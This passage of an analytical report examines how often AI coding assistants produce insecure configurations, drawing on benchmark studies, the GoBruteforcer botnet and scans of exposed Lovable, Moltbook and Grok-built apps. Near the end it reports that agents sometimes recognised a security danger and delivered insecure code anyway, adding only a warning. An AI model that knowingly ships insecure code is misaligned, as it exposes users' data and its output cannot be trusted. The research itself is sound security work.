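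The same models passed 75.3% of the individual checks, and the two figures are easier to reconcile than they look. If every check had a 75.3% chance of passing, independently of the others, a file that faced nine checks would pass them all with a probability of

0.753⁹ ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. A low pass rate for whole files is therefore what one would expect when several rules apply to each file and models miss a quarter of them. It doesn't show that the other 92% of files were dangerous.

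Severity ratings give a better idea of the danger. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang et al., 2026), a Mitsubishi Electric study, tested 11 models on 458 Terraform tasks, including GPT-5.1-codex-mini, GPT-5-mini and several open models. The generated files typically broke five to fifteen Checkov rules each. About three quarters of the violations had one of the two lowest severity ratings, and none had the highest, "critical".

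GPT-5.1-codex-mini's files contained 253 high-severity violations, or roughly one for every two tasks. The much older GPT-4o-mini had fewer violations in total (3,056 compared with 3,440) but more high-severity ones (348). Models that wrote more resources (servers, networks, storage areas and so on) tended to break more rules, so a higher total may only mean that a model wrote longer files.

Vargas and colleagues tested how much the request affects the security of the generated configuration. They gave seven models 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks. One version of each request didn't mention security, another gave general guidelines such as using encryption, and a third listed the exact scanner rules to satisfy. Three of the models were commercial: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and one they call Claude Opus 4, although they ran Opus 4.5. The other four were smaller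 open models, of which WizardCoder-33B wrote valid files most often.

The table gives the share of valid files that passed. A file passed Trivy, another scanner, if it had no problems rated medium or worse, and passed Checkov if it broke no rules.

| Model | Trivy, security not mentioned | Trivy, general guidelines | Trivy, exact rules | Checkov, exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0% | 76.1% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
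| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 73.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 36.2% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |

The first column matters most for this argument because people who want a database or a server often don't mention security. In that condition, the three commercial models wrote almost no files that passed Trivy and none that passed Checkov. The higher pass rates in the next column show that two of them could write much safer files than they did by default.

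These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary requests, because Vargas and colleagues kept only tasks that six AI models unanimously judged relevant to security. The tasks came from IaC-Eval, which Hase and colleagues also used. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) found that only 59% of IaC-Eval's reference answers passed Terraform's planning step. This matters less for security than for correctness, since the scanners check only what the tested models wrote.

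A fourth study reports an equally low figure, but it is weak evidence about defaults. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) gave 89 scenarios based on insecure files from GitHub to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only 7% of the answers were secure. However, the researchers wrote the scenarios to invite insecure code. For example, a scenario could request the outdated SHA1 algorithm for encrypting passwords, in which case the user chose the weak setting.

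The study is better evidence of how often models warn users about insecure code. GPT-4o wrote insecure code without a warning in 75% of the scenarios, and Gemini did so in 56%. When the researchers added the word "secure" to the request, those shares fell to 44% and 34%, but the share of fully secure answers rose only to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

### Valid files and secure files

The command `terraform validate` checks whether a Terraform file is well formed and consistent. The firewall rule above would pass, because opening port 22 to the world is valid Terraform. Sonar points out that a public storage bucket or an unencrypted database passes too.

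A model can therefore learn to write valid files without learning to write secure ones. WizardCoder-33B wrote valid files 77.8% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet none of its files passed Checkov, even when the request listed the rules. GPT-5.4 had the highest validity rate of the seven models, at 85.3%, but did far worse than Claude on Trivy. Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that seven models are too few to formally test whether the two abilities are related. Shaw (2026) found no significant correlation between them in *Compared to What?*, which covered 12 model configurations, still a small sample.

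Security measures sometimes make a configuration invalid. GPT-5.4 generated a configuration that encrypted log files with a key whose settings depended on those logs. Encrypting the logs was a sound idea, but Terraform rejected the file because it couldn't create either the key or the logs first.

Letting a model correct its mistakes mainly helps it produce valid configurations. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, about a quarter of files deployed successfully on the first attempt and about three quarters did within 15 attempts, because the researchers returned the error messages to the model each time. An open port or a missing encryption setting usually produces no error message, so an agent that keeps trying until the application works can still leave a port open.

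### Attacking finished applications

Besides the settings in infrastructure files, an assistant also chooses settings in the application's own code, such as how many times a visitor may try to log in. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested such settings by having Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) build a web application and then attacking it. Each agent built the application three times in each of two frameworks (ready-made foundations for web software), for 12 sessions in total.

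The agents worked through six requests, covering logins, file uploads, search, administrator pages, signed messages from another service and settings for public use. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests on each result. Twenty-five tests checked requirements in the requests, such as rejecting any upload that wasn't a CSV or JSON file. The other eight checked for protections that nobody had requested.

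None of the 12 applications limited repeated login attempts, and only three rejected the one-letter password "a". An attacker could therefore try passwords as fast as the server would answer, and some users might have chosen very weak ones. None of the applications sent the security headers that the researchers looked for, which are short instructions to a visitor's browser. One of these headers can stop a hostile website from displaying the application inside its own page. However, all 12 blocked attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder, and none revealed which email addresses had accounts.

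The agents also stored passwords properly, although the requests didn't specify how. A safe application keeps only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is slow to compute, so that someone who steals the database must spend time on every guess. Claude Code always used bcrypt, and Codex used PBKDF2 or scrypt, all of which are acceptable algorithms.

On the 25 requested features, the framework made more difference than the agent. With FastAPI, a Python framework, Claude Code passed 96% of the tests and Codex passed 92% in every run. With Next.js, a JavaScript framework, Claude Code averaged 73% and Codex 75%, and individual runs ranged from 56% to 92%.

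FastAPI has built-in components for checking input, receiving uploads and controlling which other websites may call the application. In Next.js, the agents had to write or configure these parts themselves, and they made mistakes. For example, two of Claude Code's three Next.js applications accepted `.exe` files. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to six tests that FastAPI's components handle automatically, and the rest to weaker code the agents wrote without that help. The percentages are rough because the study covered only two frameworks, with three runs of each combination. But the result suggests that a framework's developers can protect people who never read their code, whichever agent those people use.

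Standard code scanners found no problems in any of the 12 applications. They look for dangerous patterns in existing code, so they can miss the absence of a login limit, which allows unlimited password guesses. Scans can also wrongly report storage without notifications as a violation.

The scanners also found no passwords or keys in the code, perhaps because the agents had instructions to keep the main keys outside it. Without such instructions, agents often do worse. *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published in July 2026 by Xint, a company that sells automated security testing, covered 27 new applications. Some came from a careful specification for a link-shortening service, and others from a casual request for "a simple board". The models were Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Codex 5.3. None of the studies in this section tested Fable 5.

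After removing duplicates and false alarms, Xint counted 196 flaws in the new applications and rated 23 of them critical. Eleven of the 23 involved exposed secrets, mainly default or predictable signing keys like the repeated ones that Invicti found. Six more were in a category that includes leaving on a debugging mode meant for development. So as many as 17 of the 23 critical flaws may have been bad settings, fixable by changing a value. The 11 flaws involving exposed secrets were in at most 11 of the 27 applications, or 41%.

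Xint also found clear improvement. Its researchers expected many injection flaws, which let an attacker type commands into a form and have the database or browser run them, but found few because recent models used safe methods without being told to. The generated code also usually checked that a user owned a post before letting them edit it. However, nearly every project was missing limits on requests and other heavy use, which agrees with Ong and Vikati's findings.

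The severity ratings come from Xint's own product. The company describes its findings as proven exploitable in one part of the report and as "not exploit-proven" in another. The second description is safer to rely on, because the company adds there that nobody ran the findings as live attacks.

If these studies are roughly right, almost every generated file breaks some security rule, but far fewer contain a serious fault. That would be enough to support the premise, which requires only an appreciable share of insecure files. The share an outsider could exploit is still unknown because it depends on what else protects each system.

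### Worse than what?

People also write insecure configurations. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier surveys of infrastructure scripts. One found at least one weakness in 10% to 40% of scripts, depending on the project, and the other in 18% to 33%. These figures are not comparable to the 92% of generated files that failed in DPIaC-Eval, because the older surveys looked for fewer than ten kinds of weakness, such as passwords written into the file. For some models, the files that Hase and colleagues tested broke nearly 200 different Checkov rules, and a longer list of rules flags more files, whether a person or a model wrote them.

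Shaw made a fairer comparison by running the same three scanners on model-generated files and 634 human-written templates. He gave 100 tasks to nine models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and ran some models in more than one reasoning mode, which produced 1,196 files. Small files have more violations per resource than large ones, so he compared only files with similar numbers of resources. The files from each combination of model and reasoning mode had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many violations per resource as the human-written templates.

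The gap was widest for files with a single resource, at 4.9 times. For files with 20 or more resources, it was 1.4 times and not statistically significant. Shaw notes that people are least likely to review short files carefully, because a few lines of storage settings look obviously correct.

There are several reasons to treat the ratio as approximate:

- By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open SSH port. Without those tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times as many violations as the human-written templates.
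- Only 15 tasks expressed no preference about security, and these are the ones that test defaults. The ratio for them was 4.0, but it fell to 2.5 when an independent researcher sorted the tasks by slightly different rules. Shaw concludes that the sample is too small to measure defaults.
- The software that counted resources missed many in generated CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, which made up a fifth of the total. This inflates the number of violations per resource and can make a large file look like a small one, so part of the 4.9 may be an error of measurement.

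Terraform files mostly avoid the counting problem. Generated files averaged 4.6 violations per resource and human-written files 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. These averages aren't adjusted for file size, and the generated files were about ten times as large. Since larger files usually have fewer violations per resource, comparing files of similar size would probably widen the gap. The generated files seem to be worse than the human-written ones, but how much worse is uncertain.

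The templates weren't written for the same tasks, and many were curated examples rather than files from working systems, so they are a poor guide to what professional engineers deploy. They may be a better guide to the samples the web shop's owner might otherwise have copied.

GitGuardian reports that commits made with Claude Code's help in 2025 leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept and publish, and can override warnings or ask for insecure code.

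The comparison has other weaknesses. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion commits, and

28.65 million ÷ 1.94 billion ≈ 1.5%

so the rate appears to be the number of secrets per commit, not the share of commits with a leak. If Claude Code's commits are larger than average, they could contain more secrets each without being any more careless line by line. They may also come disproportionately from new projects, or from projects that connect to many outside services and so need more keys. The 1.5% covers all public commits, including those that people wrote with AI tools, so it isn't a rate for unaided programmers either.

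Between 2024 and 2025, the number of new secrets rose by 34% while the number of commits rose by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6% as AI coding tools spread. It therefore seems unlikely that these tools double the leak rate of everyone who adopts them, though better habits elsewhere could have offset some of the effect.

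## Known attacks and exposures involving generated configurations

If AI assistants already set insecure defaults at scale, some of the resulting systems should have turned up in attacks or in researchers' scans. The closest case is GoBruteforcer, a botnet that guesses passwords on servers. Check Point Research, which ran the test behind the web shop example, partly blames AI-generated configurations for the botnet's success.

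### GoBruteforcer's targets and usernames

GoBruteforcer takes over Linux servers and uses them to find other servers and guess their passwords. Researchers first described it in 2023, and Check Point began seeing a more sophisticated version in mid-2025. It attacks the database programs MySQL and PostgreSQL, the web-based MySQL management tool phpMyAdmin, and FTP, an old file-transfer service. Its operators steal data from captured servers and sell access to them. On one captured server, Check Point found tools for emptying cryptocurrency wallets and a file of about 23,000 wallet addresses. Public transaction records indicate that at least some of the thefts succeeded.

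To log in to databases, the botnet tries passwords that its operators draw from a pool of roughly 375 to 600 common weak ones. The operators change the usernames several times a week. These include `appuser`, `newuser` and `myuser`, and the web shop's file also uses `myuser` as its account name. Some campaigns use names that suit a particular kind of victim, such as `cryptouser` for cryptocurrency projects and `wpuser` for WordPress sites.

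Check Point tested two assistants, which it doesn't name in its text, and both also put stock usernames of this kind in their MySQL files. Check Point gives one example from each, so the test shows that these usernames can overlap with the botnet's list, but not how often they do.

### How many servers could be vulnerable

Check Point took its count of possible targets from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan listed about 2.23 million MySQL servers and 560,000 PostgreSQL servers that anyone could reach on their usual ports. Check Point then compared the botnet's passwords with about 10 million leaked ones and found an overlap of 2.44%. Applying that share to the servers gives

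2,230,000 × 0.0244 ≈ 54,400 MySQL servers

560,000 × 0.0244 ≈ 13,700 PostgreSQL servers

or about 68,000 in total. Check Point's own MySQL figure is 54,600, probably because it used less rounded inputs, and its summary gives the total as "more than 50,000".

The 2.44% overlap is probably the share of leaked accounts whose password the botnet would try. It corresponds to 244,000 of the 10 million leaked passwords, and a pool of a few hundred passwords can't match that many different ones. The overlap therefore probably counts repeats, so that `123456` counts once for every leaked account that used it.

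Check Point calls the figure of 68,000 servers a rough upper limit, because a server with a listed password may still be safe. The botnet also has to guess a username, and the server has to accept logins to that account from outside. Check Point didn't try to log in to the servers, unlike Cui and Stolfo, who tried factory passwords, so the share that meets both conditions is unknown.

The limit could also be too low, because it is based on the assumption that databases have weak passwords about as often as the leaked accounts do. Administrators may choose better passwords than website users, but they may also keep sample values such as `rootpassword`, which few people would choose for a personal account. The total also leaves out the 5.7 million FTP servers that Shodan listed.

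The true number, whatever it is, includes every database with a weak password, no matter who or what chose the password, so it is not an estimate of how many vulnerable servers AI assistants configured.

### Whether AI-generated examples helped the botnet

Check Point's summary of its GoBruteforcer report names the mass reuse of AI-generated server examples as one of two factors driving the current attacks. In the body of the report, Check Point is more cautious, writing that it doesn't think GoBruteforcer specifically targets AI-assisted servers and that widespread use of language models "may help" the attacks succeed. SecurityWeek's *GoBruteforcer Botnet Targeting Crypto, Blockchain Projects* likewise opens with the claim that AI-generated deployments fuel the botnet's spread and quotes the cautious version further down.

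The cautious version fits the evidence better. Check Point notes that most of the usernames circulated for years in database tutorials, vendor documentation and forum answers, and that many people copied them onto working servers. Weak passwords were also a common way to break in before coding agents became popular. Check Point cites a 2024 Google report in which weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.2% of initial break-ins to cloud systems. The one compromised database that Check Point could describe probably belonged to an older cryptocurrency product, so it is unlikely to have been a recent AI-assisted installation.

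The passwords seem more likely to have come from people than from models. The sample that Check Point published includes `woaini` and `anhyeuem`, which mean "I love you" in Chinese and Vietnamese. People choose passwords like these, but an assistant writing a database file probably wouldn't. Check Point bases its case against assistants on usernames, which matter less because the botnet also tries `root`, MySQL's master account.

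The evidence is stronger for Check Point's other factor, old software bundles such as XAMPP. XAMPP installs a web server, a database and an FTP server together, with weak default passwords unless the administrator runs a separate security tool. GoBruteforcer's built-in FTP list contains passwords specific to XAMPP, so its operators evidently meant to target those installations. No entry on the published lists points as clearly to configurations generated by a language model rather than copied from a tutorial.

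Assistants could still make matters worse even if attackers don't know or care whether an assistant wrote the configuration. A list that works against people who copied a tutorial also works against people whose assistant learned from that tutorial. If assistants lead many more beginners to run databases with these settings, attackers can get into more servers with the same list.

The most direct way to separate the influence of AI from that of tutorials would be to find an attacker's list containing values that models write and tutorials don't. `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, the password Irregular got most often from Claude, would be a good marker, whereas `myuser` could have come from either source. Decoy servers like NETSCOUT's could show when such passwords first appear in attacks.

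Investigators could also use saved conversations or the project's history to record who or what wrote the configuration of each compromised server, and do the same for similar servers that weren't compromised. If assistants had written 40% of the configuration files in both groups, the comparison would show no difference in risk from using an assistant. A port scan can't show who or what wrote a database's configuration.

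Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to set up a database with an assistant or with a tutorial, then checking which usernames, passwords and open ports remained a month later. This would also provide the comparison that the five premises lack.

### Four layers that can set a default

Many AI-built applications have exposed data to people who didn't need to guess a password. Suppose the owner of the web shop had used Lovable, an app-building platform, and stored her orders in Supabase. Pages built this way often request records directly from the database, using a key that Supabase designed to be public and that every visitor's browser receives. Row-level security is supposed to limit what each visitor can do with the key. If the orders table lacks it, a stranger may be able to read every customer's order.

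Four layers help decide whether strangers can see the orders:

- The model writes the commands that create the table, and it may or may not include access rules.
- The platform's instructions are text that the platform sends to the model along with her request. They could require the model to protect every table.
- The platform's publishing setting decides who can open the finished application.
- The database's own default applies to anything that nobody specified.

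PostgreSQL, the database program that Supabase uses, leaves row-level security off by default for new tables. Supabase turns it on automatically for tables created in its control panel. But scripts, outside tools and AI agents can create tables without the panel, and those tables may lack the protection, according to *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026). A person using the control panel could therefore get a safer default than an AI agent working on the same database.

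With Supabase, the danger comes from a line that the model left out, whereas the web shop's MySQL file was insecure because its `rootpassword` line overrode the safe default in Oracle's image.

### Lovable applications without row-level security

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that he could extract the email addresses of about 500 people from a website built with Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that he and a colleague then ran a script on 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them (10.3%), visitors could read database records that proper access rules would have withheld. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

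The true share of faulty projects may have been higher, because the script looked only at homepages and the showcase presumably contained some of the more polished projects. However, Palmer doesn't report how many of the 170 exposed sensitive data rather than something harmless, such as a table of public product descriptions.

Palmer had the problem listed as CVE-2025-48757 in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The entry also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Because of this objection, the US government's catalogue labels the flaw "Disputed" (NVD, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*).

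The flaw had at least two causes. PostgreSQL left new tables unprotected by default, and the model didn't add adequate rules. In *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) attributes the flaw to "default insufficient" rules in the generated projects. He specifies in his disclosure to Lovable that the rules could be too weak unless the user asked for stronger ones, which fits the meaning of a default. Lovable's instructions to the model may also have contributed, but Palmer scanned finished websites and couldn't see what the instructions contained.

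The database's default doesn't explain every fault. When Palmer retested the original website in May, it had access rules that seemed to work for people who had logged in, but people who hadn't could still read and add records. Lovable had introduced a security scan in April, but Palmer found that it checked only whether a rule existed, so a faulty one could pass.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and chat. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. In January 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone could read and change its entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the exposed data included 1.5 million tokens that controlled agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of the messages contained working keys to other companies' services, so the damage could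 have spread beyond Moltbook.

The count of 1.5 million tokens overstates how many people were at risk. Only about 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each, and nothing stopped one person from registering huge numbers of agents. The email addresses are a better guide to the harm people could have suffered.

Wiz traced the exposure to one missing Supabase setting, row-level security. Moltbook's maintainer needed four rounds of fixes because the researchers kept finding open tables, and closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz made contact. Row-level security applies to one table at a time, so an agent that creates ten tables without it leaves ten separate gaps.

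As with the Lovable projects, PostgreSQL's default was unsafe and the AI that built Moltbook didn't correct it. Wiz doesn't name the AI tool, so it is unclear whether a platform's instructions contributed. The publishing setting didn't cause the exposure, because Moltbook was meant to be a public website.

### Red Access and the publishing setting

Some applications were exposed without any flaw in their database rules, because anyone who found the address could open them. In May 2026, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that the Israeli security company Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other web assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Axios put the number containing sensitive corporate data at about 5,000.

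The better figure for applications exposing sensitive data is probably about 2,000. Red Access, in a contributed article for The Hacker News (2026), wrote that roughly 5,000 of the assets "looked corporate" and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* reports that close to 2,000 of about 5,000 unprotected applications seemed to reveal private data. That is about 0.5% of the 380,000, but many of those were presumably meant to be public. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of applications that their owners wanted to keep private.

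Red Access found the applications through ordinary Google and Bing searches of the platforms' own web domains. This method misses applications on their owners' domains and those that search engines haven't listed, and it can't establish whether the contents are real. Axios confirmed that several applications were exposed, including one with a health company's clinical trials and another with a Brazilian bank's financial information. WIRED couldn't confirm that the data it saw was as real or sensitive as it looked. Red Access said it had contacted a few dozen apparent owners who confirmed that their data was exposed.

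The companies didn't deny that the applications were public, but they disputed what this meant:

- Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an application is public or private and can change the setting with one click. He also complained that Red Access had given Replit only 24 hours' notice.
- Lovable said that the report it received contained no addresses or technical details that it could investigate. It told WIRED that configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility".
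- Wix, which owns Base44, described public access as a user's choice and said that turning off the access controls took a deliberate action. It added that two of the examples appeared to be test sites or to contain AI-generated data.
- Netlify didn't respond to either publication.

Whether these were insecure defaults depends on which option the platform had preselected. Red Access told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. If so, the unsafe value came from the publishing setting. Wix's reply implies that on Base44 the owner had to switch the protection off. If that's right, the exposure there was the owner's choice. Both accounts could be true of different platforms, since Axios doesn't specify which tools Red Access meant. Masad's point that users can choose doesn't show which option was preselected, because people can usually change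 a default.

The model may be partly to blame where it built an internal tool without a login. Joel Margolis, a security researcher who often comes across such exposures, told WIRED that AI coding tools do what people ask and won't take extra steps to make the result secure. WIRED also described an earlier wave of leaks from Amazon's S3 storage service, when companies such as Verizon exposed files by mistake. Customers had misconfigured their storage, but many in the security industry partly blamed Amazon for its confusing settings.

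### Later scans in 2026

In September 2026, the security company UpGuard published a much larger search for readable Supabase databases. It checked about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases, or about 5%, with a table that anyone could read. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* reports that more than half of them, 9,104, held personal data. UpGuard mostly judged this from table and field names, as Antipov explains, but it examined a few databases more closely. One belonged to a parking service with over 100,000 customers, and another contained personal details of 25,000 people who had dealt with an African country's consular service.

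UpGuard's search also covered applications that people wrote without AI, so the 5% isn't a rate for generated configurations. The search mainly tested for one common table name and could have missed open tables with other names.

The Hamburg security firm Crissy Field studied Lovable projects and published its results with the newspaper Handelsblatt in November. The firm found 159,041 projects in a public web archive covering December 2025 to September 2026, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. In 24,664 of those, or 71%, the page sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026). Some of these cases are harmless, since a shop has to send its product list to everyone. The records contained email addresses in 7,403 of the projects, though a business may publish a contact address on purpose.

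The most useful figure is the number of projects with sensitive data. Crissy Field used an automated classifier, which flagged roughly 4,000 projects, as Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reports. The exposed material included passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. Ganglani describes the flagged projects as 15.9% of all the Lovable projects that used Supabase, but the numbers work only as a share of the 24,664 that sent out records:

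24,664 × 0.159 ≈ 3,920

The flagged projects are about 11% of the 34,545 Supabase projects. The classifier flagged a project only if it was at least 85% confident that the project exposed sensitive data. If those confidence levels are accurate, at least 3,300 of the flagged projects did.

The 11% is close to the 10.3% that Palmer found in 2025, but this doesn't show that the rate stayed the same, because Palmer took projects from a showcase and counted those with inadequate access rules, whether or not their data was sensitive. Crissy Field's method also can't identify which layer is at fault in each project. A missing rule may come from PostgreSQL's default, while a rule that lets everyone read passport scans comes from the person or tool that wrote it.

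The publishing problem recurred with Grok, xAI's assistant. In November, the security firm Claroc reported 35,578 applications made with Grok's Build mode that opened without a login. Many were harmless, but others contained a hospital's staff roster and a clinical briefing about a patient in intensive care, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*. Grok can build and publish an application in the same chat, so the sharing setting may be all that keeps a private experiment from becoming a public website.

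These scans are better evidence of generated insecure defaults than GoBruteforcer, because many of the exposed applications certainly came from AI tools. They are weaker evidence of bulk attacks, because researchers rather than criminals made the published discoveries. An attacker wouldn't need a list of passwords, though, to read a table that is open to anyone. In the model of bulk attacks, m is 1 for such a table, as it was for the open MongoDB databases that intruders erased in 2017.

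### Which layer could have prevented each exposure

Several layers can leave the same gap open, so it helps to ask whether a safe choice at one layer alone would have kept strangers out.

| Case | Model | Platform's instructions | Publishing setting | Database's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop's MySQL file | Yes, with a random password | Yes, if the model obeyed them | Yes, if Docker kept ports private | No, the file overrides it |
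| Lovable project with no access rules | Yes | Yes, if the model obeyed them | Only if the project was meant to be private | Yes |
| Lovable project with faulty rules | Yes | Perhaps | Only if the project was meant to be private | No |
| Moltbook | Yes | Unknown, because Wiz doesn't name the tool | No | Yes |
| Internal tool open to anyone | Yes, with a proper login | Yes, if the model obeyed them | Yes | Depends on how the tool stores its data |

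In the table, Docker's rule for ports takes the place of a publishing setting, because the web shop's owner didn't use an app-building platform.

Having row-level security on by default would have protected Moltbook and the Lovable projects that had no rules, even if the model had still omitted them. When row-level security is on and no rules exist, Supabase returns no records to the visitor. The applications would have failed visibly, giving their builders a reason to investigate, whereas with the protection off they appeared to work.

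The platform's instructions are the hardest layer to assess, because a missing rule looks the same from outside whether the instructions never mentioned it or the model didn't follow them. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving the same model the same requests with and without the platform's instructions, then comparing the tables it created. None of these scans did so, because they all examined applications that were already online.

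## Ways to make generated defaults safe

Researchers have compared how different instructions affect a coding agent, but not an app-building platform. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) traced how flaws had entered real applications, then had an agent redo the work with other instructions and other models. The causes they found are a good place to start, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

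### What goes wrong in generated applications

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable and collected 9,041 applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. They picked 200 at random from the web applications that were online. AI auditors proposed flaws, and the researchers counted a flaw only if two of them judged it exploitable. They found 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 applications.

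Only 135 of the flaws were in configuration, but the researchers rated 40 of these (30%) critical, compared with 17% of the flaws in application code.

To test remedies, they chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. In another condition, the request also said that the code should be ready for production. The table gives the causes of all 1,186 flaws and how often the 70 returned under these two conditions.

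| Cause | Example | Share of flaws | Returned, baseline | Returned, "ready for production" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security rule that nobody stated | Outside text goes onto a page unchecked | 55.5% | 24.2% | 6.1% |
| Design meant for a demonstration | Access tokens sit in the browser with no real encryption | 14.7% | 31.0% | 11.9% |
| Protection added in only some places | A new key check leaves 11 older functions open | 9.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
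| Repair that weakened security | A login bypass gets around an error | 8.4% | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Step left to the user | The user publishes a database backup on GitHub | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Temporary code never finished | A note says to add the password check later | 4.2% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Invented technical feature | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist | 1.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
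| Insecure request | The user asks for a toy cipher to protect a key | 0.8% | 8.3% | 25.0% |

Across all 70 flaws, the production wording reduced the rate at which they returned from 25.7% to 11.0%. A security-hardening skill, a reusable set of instructions that the agent loads, reduced it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its changes only reduced it to 23.8%, although an earlier version of the paper had ranked that request among the most effective.

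A request full of detailed technical instructions sharply raised the rate, to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the instructions literally and had less room for its own judgement about security. Someone who copies an expert-sounding prompt from the internet may therefore get a less secure application than someone who asks in plain words.

The experiment measured only whether a known flaw came back, so a run that avoided it but introduced a different one counted as a success. Some rows of the table are also based on very few runs. For example, the rate for insecure requests rose from 8.3% to 25.0%, which is one run in 12 to three in 12.

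In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned, the agent had acknowledged the danger and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. Better knowledge alone wouldn't have fixed those cases, but a check that stopped the agent from finishing might have.

### Training models to choose closed settings

AI developers can train a model on examples in which it runs a proper random generator instead of making up a password, and opens a port only as far as the task requires. A chatbot that can't run programs could still write a file with no password in it. For the web shop, two changed lines would do most of the work:

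```yaml
      MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: ${DB_ROOT_PASSWORD:?set this first}
    ports:
      - "127.0.0.1:3306:3306"
```

The first line makes Docker stop with an error until the owner supplies a root password. The port line now blocks outside connections. The line for `myuser` would need the same change as the root password line.

Experiments on ordinary code give some support for this kind of training. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared further training on secure examples with three ways of rewording the request. It covered five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, and ten types of weakness. Further training removed the most weaknesses, but some of the repairs introduced new ones, often in the code added to check user input. Missing limits on repeated requests, similar to the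 missing login limits in Amplifying's tests, were among the hardest faults to remove.

Waiting for better models looks less promising. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, a model weaker than the baseline did worse (39.5%), but a stronger one did no better (26.2%). *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a vendor's series of tests, reports an average security pass rate of 56%, which has barely changed between editions. GPT-5.5 reached 68%, while six of the 11 models in the summer 2026 edition scored between 50% and 53%.

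That spread suggests that developers could do more. Some models can already write much safer files than they do by default, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when Vargas and colleagues added general security guidelines to their requests. Training such models would partly mean getting them to use that skill by default. The result might be unreliable, though. In the password tests, changing "generate" to "suggest" was enough to stop some agents from using a generator.

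### Instructions and checks around the model

The company that builds a coding agent decides what surrounds the model, including its standing instructions and tools, and these choices can affect how secure the generated code is. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a study for the security consultancy IOActive, Flood (2026) gave 730 requests that didn't mention security to 27 combinations of models and tools, and used automated detectors to score the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own, 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex app and 83.8% in Codex with a security skill. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% on its own and 63.4% in Claude Code.

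The size of these gains is uncertain. Flood didn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the tools, and his report gives three different vulnerability rates for Python. StarCoder2, a small open model, also outscored GPT-5.4 on its own, which may mean the detectors favour simple code.

The gains, whatever their cause, didn't extend far into container configuration. The detectors found flaws in 396 of 405 Dockerfiles, the files that describe how to build a container. Since only nine had no detected flaws, at least 21 of the 30 Dockerfiles written by the two versions of Codex were flawed, if each combination wrote the same number.

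Unlike an instruction, an automatic check that blocks deployment gives the agent an error message that an open port wouldn't normally produce. In a small demonstration in Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), three agents each built a document-sharing site twice, with a Datadog tool that refuses to install risky software packages. The tool blocked outdated packages in four of the six builds, and in at least three of those four, the agent then installed newer versions with no known flaws.

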